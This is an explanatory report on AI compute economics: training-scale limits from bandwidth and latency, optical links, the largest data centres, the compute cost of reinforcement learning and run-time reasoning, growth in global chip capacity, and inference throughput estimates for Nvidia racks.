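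The advantage of racks also depends on the job. In the coding-agent test by Quilici and colleagues, eight-chip B200 and B300 servers outperformed the racks per dollar on MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights. On the racks, the software that assigns requests to chips was a bottleneck, and some of the code for spreading the model across many chips was not yet well tuned. But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, did not fit on a B200 server. At half a byte each, its weights would take up 1,400 of the server's 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

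### Why very large training runs lose efficiency

Training puts a different strain on links, because a developer who wants a bigger model in the same time must put more chips to work on it at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far this can go for a run of three months. They used the "Chinchilla" rule, that a model with N weights makes the best use of computation when it trains on about 20N tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so:

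training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Doubling the weights therefore quadruples the computation and the number of chips. But the arithmetic in one layer for one batch of text only about doubles, so each chip gets a smaller piece of each matrix multiplication.

Small pieces are inefficient. For each token, a chip with a square slice of d × d weights does arithmetic in proportion to d² but exchanges data in proportion to d. When d halves, the arithmetic falls to a quarter and the traffic only to a half. The two take equal time when:

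d = 4C ÷ 3B

Here C is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, and B is how many numbers the network can deliver per second. For a server of eight H100s treated as one large chip, d is about 26,400. Memory bandwidth sets a similar minimum for the number of tokens in each piece.

With H100 servers on an ordinary scale-out network, the pieces become too small at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of that size would produce a model with around 15 trillion weights and would need about 2.6 million H100s working at their full rated 16-bit speed. The A100's limit is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 to the H100 than the links and memory did.

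A larger run is still possible, but it wastes more of the hardware. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, the share of arithmetic capacity in use typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times as many chips do only four times as much work.

### The latency wall

Extra chips stop helping altogether once training runs reach about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains why, using a model with 120 layers as an example. In each training step, the batch passes forward and backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. These 480 multiplications have to happen in sequence. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start the work on the chip and exchange results, so a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

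The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. If B now stands for the batch size in tokens, the largest model that can finish in time is:

N = training time × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

With three months and a batch of 4 million tokens, this gives about 400 trillion weights. Putting that into 120N² gives the limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Larger batches help with both limits because they give each chip more tokens to work on and reduce the number of steps. In the latency formula, doubling the batch size doubles the largest possible model and so quadruples the computation. But a batch is used to estimate how each weight should change, and beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is precise enough that more text adds little.

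Nobody has published good evidence on how the critical batch size grows for the largest models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it rises with the cube root of the number of weights, which roughly cancels the effect of the extra layers in a larger model. Epoch AI also tried a rule from Zhang and colleagues (2024) under which the batch grows faster, almost with the square root of the training data. Under this rule, efficiency falls at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. The rule implies a batch of about 113 million tokens for a model with 15 trillion weights. If the batch grows faster still, as in a rule based on DeepSeek's experiments, efficiency falls only at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

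Better hardware moves the limits less. The table gives the point at which efficiency begins to fall for models that use all their weights for every token.

| Hardware | Efficiency falls beyond |
|---|---|
| H100 servers on an ordinary scale-out network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink-speed links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

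Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure since 2017, according to Epoch AI, so the last row looks far off.

The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP figure is out of date for new systems because it assumes scale-up domains of eight chips. In the paper's simplified formula, the bandwidth limit rises with the square of the domain's size if everything else per chip stays the same. Going from 8 chips to 72 would raise the limit about 80-fold, to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Latency starts to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, regardless of bandwidth.

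All these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, since a twofold error in the batch size or the latency changes the result fourfold. The calculation also assumes that chips never fail and mostly ignores how the network is wired. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a later model of AI systems, treats the wiring as a separate limit, based on how much data can cross between two halves of a cluster. But it leaves out congestion, which could be serious with millions of chips.

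### Copper and optical links

Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack partly because copper cables don't reach far. At the speed of current NVLink cables, plain copper works only up to roughly two metres. Longer links need optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back.

Transceivers use a lot of energy. A conventional one that carries 1.6 terabits per second draws about 30 watts, or 19 picojoules per bit, according to Nvidia. The chips in an NVL72 rack can send 518 terabits per second in total, so optical NVLink would need about 650 transceivers, counting both ends, which would draw 19 kilowatts. This agrees with Jensen Huang's statement in 2024 that copper saved about 20 kilowatts per rack, out of roughly 120.

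Nvidia has since introduced network switches with the optical parts inside the chip package. It says these need about 9 watts for the same 1.6 terabits per second, or 6 picojoules per bit. At that rate, the optical links for an NVL72 would draw about 6 kilowatts, which makes domains of several racks much more practical. Google already uses optical links to join the racks in its pods. Optics would do little about the latency wall, because much of the delay occurs inside the chips, and light takes half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of fibre.

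### The largest single sites

The number of chips at one site has grown much faster than the bandwidth of their links. Epoch AI found that the largest computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The nine-month doubling cited earlier for the largest supercomputers comes from an older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

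In September 2024 the record holder was Colossus 1, a data centre now owned by SpaceXAI, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million that July, and its *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November. The growth rate is uncertain because it is based on about ten record holders. When the researchers varied their estimates of capacity and opening dates, most results were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

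Growth is now likely to pause. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that the largest site in January 2028 will be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.1 million for the largest site in July 2026. That is growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but the trend line would be at about 5 million by then.

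These sites are approaching the scale at which the older H100 servers would lose efficiency. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for three months, it could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at its full rated 16-bit speed, or about 3.4 × 10²⁷ at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Hyperion at 40% would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁸. Both runs would be far below the limit calculated for 72-chip racks.

### Training across several sites

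A developer can also train one model across several sites, mainly to avoid having to deliver enough electricity to one place, which is hard. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives the example of Colossus, which relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a network of sites across the United States could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the links between the sites had enough bandwidth.

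Data parallelism suits this arrangement because the sites need to exchange data only once per step. Suppose two sites train a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens over three months, using batches of 4 million tokens. A step takes about 1.6 seconds. At two bytes per weight, each site must receive 2 terabytes in that time, or 1.3 terabytes per second. The scale-out connections of just 13 GB300 chips can carry that much. If the sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, the signal takes about 5 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters in a 1.6-second step.

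The data rate each site needs grows quickly with the size of the model, because the sites have more results to exchange and less time for each step. With 15 trillion weights and the same batch size, each site would have to receive about 290 terabytes per second. A batch of 113 million tokens would reduce that to about 10 terabytes per second. Developers can also let each site take many steps before combining results, though this changes the training process and may make the model worse. Epoch AI reports that training across several campuses is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

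## What reasoning power means and how much compute it uses

Since late 2024, AI developers have been training language models to work through a problem in writing before answering it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought and the models that write it reasoning models. OpenAI released the first well-known ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the chips generate all of them in decode, the stage in which memory bandwidth limits speed.

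Growth in AI's "reasoning power" can mean that models solve harder problems, that they spend more computation on each problem, or that the world has more computation available for reasoning. These can move in opposite directions.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes ability as a curve showing a model's score on a task for each amount of money, time or tokens used. A benchmark result is usually one point on that curve. Testers can compare two models by their scores when both use the same amount, or by how much each needs to reach the same score.

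Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares the tokens and money that models need to reach the same score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the total cost fell about 3-fold, less than the 9-fold drop in tokens. Price is only a rough guide to computation because it includes the seller's profit, but GPT-5.2, the more capable model, probably used less computation as well.

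Total use can still rise, because people give cheaper and better models more to do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### How reinforcement learning trains reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows the training on text, which developers call pre-training, and works by trial and error. The model writes several solutions to a problem, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Software checks each solution, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful ones more likely.

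Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion weights, shows how to count the computation. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Microsoft ran 90 rounds of RL with 64 problems per round and eight solutions per problem. If a solution averages 10,000 tokens, which is Epoch AI's reading of a graph, then:

tokens = 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million

RL compute = 6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

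This is less than 0.01% of what pre-training used. Microsoft needed so little RL partly because it had first trained the model to imitate chains of thought from o3-mini, an OpenAI model.

In pre-training, a model can learn something from every token, but in RL it gets a single score for a 10,000-token solution. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

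### Did reinforcement learning run out of room?

RL compute started from almost nothing, so it could grow very fast at first. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said o3 had used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning RL compute. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought "huge gains". He added that companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

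Outsiders have had to estimate the actual amounts.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | less than 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |

In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI forecast that this growth would soon slow. Once RL takes up a large share of a training run, it can grow only as fast as the whole run, and the largest runs were growing about 4-fold a year. We can reproduce the forecast from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2025, when the largest training runs used a little over 10²⁶. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and the largest runs grow 4-fold a year, RL catches up in about 11 months. Epoch AI itself estimated that RL would probably catch up by 2026, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

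In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much computation as pre-training. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. By his estimate, RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. There seem to be no public figures for 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say how fast RL compute is growing now.

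The slowdown in progress has not appeared. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The best score was 147 in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and 166 in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. That is still about 14 points a year, and most of the rise came after RL compute should have caught up. Perhaps better training problems and methods mattered more than the amount of RL compute, a possibility Epoch AI raised in its forecast. Growth in run-time compute, the computation used while answering, could also have made up the difference.

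### Spending computation at run time

The simplest way to use more run-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. Each token takes about two operations for every weight in use, or about 64 billion operations per token for Kimi K2.6. A direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations, and a response 30 times as long takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, plus an amount for attention that grows with length. The user's KV cache also grows, from about 35 megabytes to 1 gigabyte, so the same chips can serve fewer people at once.

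A model can also make several attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts, but someone still has to recognise the right answer. METR cites experiments by Brown and colleagues (2024) in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, common methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

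In an agent loop, the model runs a program or a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Every round adds text to the model's context. When the context gets too long, the software can replace the older text with a summary, so an agent can use far more tokens in total than fit in its context at once.

There seems to be no regular data series on tokens per answer. The best long-run figure is Ord's estimate that the tokens AI systems generate per task have grown about 100,000-fold in seven years, or 5.2-fold a year, while the models' size grew about 4,000-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. The tasks also became much longer, so these figures do not show how many tokens a model needs for a given problem. The number needed for a fixed level of performance has often fallen. On several benchmarks, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same result, and o3 needed about three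 times as many as GPT-5.

### What each further gain costs

OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against run-time compute, both on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that apparently steady progress on such a chart requires compute to grow exponentially.

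OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord infers that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, increasing run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He finds the same rise from 20% to 80% for several other reasoning models, though some level off earlier.

In the middle of the range, the run-time curve is roughly:

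accuracy in % = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

Each additional 10 points therefore multiplies the compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Suppose an answer costs $1 when the model is right 20% of the time.

| Accuracy | Cost per answer | Cost of the last 10 points | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | | $5 |
| 30% | $2.20 | $1.20 | $7.20 |
| 40% | $4.60 | $2.50 | $12 |
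| 50% | $10 | $5.40 | $20 |
| 60% | $22 | $12 | $36 |
| 70% | $46 | $25 | $66 |
| 80% | $100 | $54 | $125 |

The step from 70% to 80% costs 46 times as much as the step from 20% to 30%. The last column is the cost of an answer divided by its chance of being right. For a user who can check answers, buying many cheap attempts at $5 per success is always better than paying for long ones only if every problem has a 20% chance of success on every try. In practice a model may nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve others, and then only a longer attempt helps with the hard ones.

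### Newer measurements

The largest recent test comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. They limited each attempt to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The limit was 10 million for FrontierMath, compared with the usual 1 million, and 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, compared with the usual 64,000. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

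Larger budgets raised scores substantially on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the cybersecurity tests and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model has to build on its earlier actions. Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Real users often can't supply that information, so they may see smaller gains.

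The newer models also got more out of large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the improvement between generations mainly to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens. This fits with the FrontierMath example, because a model can need fewer tokens for old problems and still benefit from using millions more on problems that its predecessors could not solve. But according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks.

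AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on computation changes both AI systems' scores and how fast they seem to be improving. A published doubling time for ability therefore means little unless the limit is also stated.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After checking the proof, OpenAI reran the problem with varying amounts of run-time compute. With more compute, the model found the proof in up to 48% of attempts, according to *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a post on a personal website. This figure is weak evidence of how often the model would solve open problems in general, because OpenAI chose a problem that a model had already solved.

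### Is the cost of reasoning a lasting burden?

Ord argues that AI developers have improved their models' reasoning by using more compute at run time. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for a long chain of thought each time someone asks a question. The first reasoning models raised the cost of training by only about 1%. Most of their improvement came from chains of thought around 30 times as long, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

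More RL could reduce the need for long answers, but Ord considers it a poor substitute. The slopes of the o1 charts imply that a 100-fold increase in run-time compute gives the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Such increases were worthwhile while RL was a tiny part of training, but once RL and pre-training use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5.

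Ord measures a large improvement by the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to need about 100 times more pre-training. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more run-time compute has a similar effect. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar ratio, in which about 25 times more run-time compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as run-time compute, Ord concludes that a GPT-sized step through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL training. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres and using five years of the world's electricity production.

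In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that longer outputs account for much of what RL achieves, and that raising run-time compute is often more efficient than raising RL compute. But it considered the 10,000-to-100 exchange rate, the main input to the millionfold estimate, unreliable because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers. Better training methods can also make the RL curve much steeper. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such methods. Epoch AI notes that the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common method, though this was measured with far less compute than o1 or o3 used.

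If the slope doubled, the millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold one. With training compute growing 4-fold a year, that would take five years instead of ten. Khatri and colleagues also found that the returns to RL follow an S-shaped curve, so a steep slope may not last.

Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of any given ability soon falls. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better software and chips. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these changes together cut the cost 5- to 10-fold a year. The 3-fold reduction in eight months in the FrontierMath example is equivalent to about 5-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later. At 5- to 10-fold a year, the $100 answer in the table above would cost $1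 after two to three years.

The rate at which costs fall varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME. At the slower rate, a 100-fold reduction takes about four years. Epoch AI warns that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so real costs may fall more slowly. There may also be a size below which a model cannot be a good general agent.

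Ord and Epoch AI are partly measuring different things. Ord looks at what the best models cost when they are new, and Epoch AI at what the same ability costs later. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. So today's expensive reasoning will probably be cheap in a few years, as Epoch AI says, but anyone who wants the newest abilities will probably keep paying more, as Ord says. Ord's point matters more for the chip supply, because developers have so far used each saving to attempt harder work.

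However, the cost per task can rise because the tasks are larger rather than because the systems are inefficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger one, which would also cost more with human workers. Ord himself gives the example of agents whose tasks become three times as long each year while their costs also triple, so they cost the same relative to a human as before.

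The comparison with people also depends on the budget. METR thinks that on most tasks today, extra spending raises an agent's score less than a person's, so agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. An agent that is much cheaper than a person for an hour's work may therefore lose that advantage on a project that takes a month.

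## How fast total computing and inference capacity is growing

Cheaper reasoning has so far led people to use more of it, so the supply of chips has to grow quickly to keep up. The growth rates Epoch AI published for that supply in 2026 range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year. They differ mainly because some describe quarterly sales and others the accumulated stock of chips, and because they cover different periods.

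*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the best-known rate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. This is the growth rate of quarterly sales, and it averages the surge of 2023 with slower growth since. One year of 6-fold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth, the rates that Juniewicz and You give in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, would multiply sales by 37.5, an average of 3.35-fold a year.

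The growth of 2023 will be hard to repeat. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia and Google shipped about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. The number of chips roughly tripled, and the average chip's capacity nearly doubled as Nvidia moved from the A100 to the H100, which counts as about three A100s. Epoch's database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. They added a third to the total in the first quarter they were counted, so a trend fitted across that date may somewhat overstate growth.

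### From quarterly sales to the total stock

The stock's growth over a year depends on how large the year's additions are compared with what was already there:

growth of the stock = 1 + (capacity added in the year ÷ stock at the start)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. Growth in 2024 can be calculated from these two figures. In the table, the stock at the end of 2024 is set to 100, and additions are assumed to grow 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

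| Year | Capacity added | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 74 | 100 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 200 | 300 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (projected) | 500 | 800 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 1,250 | 2,050 | 2.6× |

The stock's growth rate falls towards 2.5-fold a year even though additions keep growing at a steady pace. The table implies growth of about 2.8-fold from mid-2025 to mid-2026, while Epoch AI estimates 2.6-fold. The small shortfall could mean that additions are slowing further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this but says it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

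Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments of TPU computing capacity between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models.

For projections, growth of 2.5-fold a year is therefore a better starting point than 3.3-fold. Over four years, capacity would grow 39-fold at the lower rate and 119-fold at the higher one. The present level is uncertain too. If the stock was between 15 and 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, it would have reached roughly 24 to 32 million by the middle of the year at the lower rate.

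A company's computing power can grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's probably grew faster. Much of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to neither, so both could continue growing at these rates for a few more years.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

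In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all these chips could produce. It worked out the output of a single rack and multiplied it by the number of racks. The estimate appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI describes as giving its authors' views rather than the organisation's.

The rack is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Its 72 chips together have 13.4 terabytes of HBM, read it at 576 terabytes per second and perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second. They run Kimi K2.6, the open model with a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, slightly more than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

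For a batch of B users, the data movement takes:

- Weights: 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds per decode step, or about 869 milliseconds for the whole reply, including one reading for prefill
- Caches: 280 MB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.0005 milliseconds per user per step, or 0.5 × B milliseconds for the reply

The arithmetic takes:

- Prefill: 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 operations ≈ 0.7 milliseconds per user for the weights, which attention raises to about 1 × B milliseconds
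- Decode: about 0.5 × B milliseconds

Because decode is limited by memory and prefill by arithmetic, operators use chunked prefill, in which the chips process pieces of the next users' prompts while they generate replies for the current ones. The two kinds of work then overlap, so:

time for one batch = the longer of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

Data movement takes longer than arithmetic until the rack serves about 870 users, and up to that point each extra user raises its output. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and output stays at about 670,000 tokens per second.

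The crossover is approximate. Epoch AI gives the time for decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another, and the lower figure would move the crossover to about 1,090 users. The crossover also depends heavily on prompt length, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic starts to dominate at only 130 users.

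### Calibrating the estimate against real runs

Real systems are slower than this. To correct for that, Epoch AI applied the efficiencies from its 111 test runs, 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, and added a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. Epoch AI also assumed speculative decoding, which, like multi-token prediction, roughly triples decoding speed when memory is the bottleneck.

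With these adjustments, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second, a figure we can roughly reproduce. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens has to finish in 28.6 seconds. At three tokens per step, the reply takes about 330 steps, whose fixed delays add up to 1.7 seconds. That leaves 26.9 seconds for arithmetic. Each user's reply needs 1.5 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 2.3 milliseconds of it, so the rack can serve about 11,700 users at once. At 35 tokens per second each, the total is about 410,000 tokens per second.

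That batch is far above the theoretical crossover, and arithmetic is the bottleneck because the chips process eight input tokens for every token they produce. Decode alone would be limited by memory.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough chips for about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic and have more memory. The second column below shows Epoch AI's totals for all these racks. The other columns show those totals divided by 48,000 racks and then by 35 tokens per second.

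| Prompt length | Output of all racks, tokens/s | Average per rack, tokens/s | Users per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 |

Spread over everyone on earth, this is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

The estimate covers only these two chips, so it leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. But it also assumes that all of these chips serve users, when developers need some for training. Before calibration, the model overestimated output by a factor of 5 on average. Its fit to real runs is weakest at the scale that matters most, because the largest test runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

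The same chips would produce fewer tokens if they ran larger models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many GPT-5.5 tokens as Kimi K2.6 tokens.

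### What limits a rack at 128,000 tokens

At the longest context, each user's KV cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes (4.2 GiB). A GB200 rack has 12.9 terabytes of memory left after the model's weights are loaded, enough for about 2,900 users, but in Epoch AI's estimate each rack serves only about 300.

This is because, during prefill, a prompt 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic for the weights but 256 times as much for attention. The time for the weights rises from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds, and the time for attention rises from roughly 0.3 to about 75 milliseconds. At 65% efficiency, one user's prompt then takes about 130 milliseconds, so a GB200 rack can keep up with a little over 200 users.

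This assumes that every prompt is new. But a coding agent sends its whole history again after each action, and the chips can take nearly all of it from the cache, as Quilici and colleagues found. If the whole prompt is already cached in HBM, no prefill arithmetic is needed, and the rack's speed depends on how fast it can read the caches. At 35 tokens per second and three tokens per step, a step can last 86 milliseconds. The rack can read about 14 terabytes in that time, after allowing for the fixed delay and assuming 30% of its rated bandwidth. That is slightly more than its memory holds, so it could serve as many users as fit in memory, about 2,900.

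Without speculative decoding, each step would have to finish in 28.6 milliseconds, and bandwidth would limit the rack to about 800 users. With the same FLOP/s rating and context length, the rack can thus serve about 200, 800 or 2,900 users, depending on whether the prompts are cached and how the software decodes.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to compare chips on this kind of work, because inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s figures suggest (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with the chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold growth in "agentic" capacity.

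The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Each request in the modelled workload has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. A chip's result depends on its arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers. The total for all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 is 4.6 times the total for those sold up to the same quarter of 2025, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. That range covers uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but not about whether the index models the work correctly.

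Most of the growth came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they made up 50% of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but 73% of its agentic capacity. They therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit capacity as other chips did on average. Among the Blackwell chips, the newer B300 and GB300 accounted for 47% of the world's agentic capacity and the B200 and GB200 for 26%. Google's TPUv7 accounted for about 14%.

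In the index, one GB300 counts as eight H200s, although it has only about twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Much of the difference comes from the larger scale-up domain, which spreads one copy of the weights over 72 chips instead of eight. After loading Kimi K2.6, eight H200s have 628 of their 1,128 gigabytes of memory left, or 78 per chip. A 72-chip GB300 rack has 20.2 terabytes left, or about 280 gigabytes per chip, 3.6 times as much.

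The gap widens for larger models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, too much for one H200 server. Splitting them across two servers would leave about 54 gigabytes per chip for caches, a fifth of what the GB300 has, and the servers would have to exchange data over the slower scale-out network. The GB300 also performs 4-bit operations 7.6 times as fast as the H200 performs 8-bit ones. The GB300 could plausibly have an eightfold advantage for very large models, but its advantage would be smaller for a model that fits easily on one server.

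A benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve at a required speed, with an average context of about 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA reports a higher ratio on this test, with the GB300 rack serving up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is the company's best case at one required speed, and the choice of speed may overstate the racks' advantage, as it did in the earlier comparison with H100 servers.

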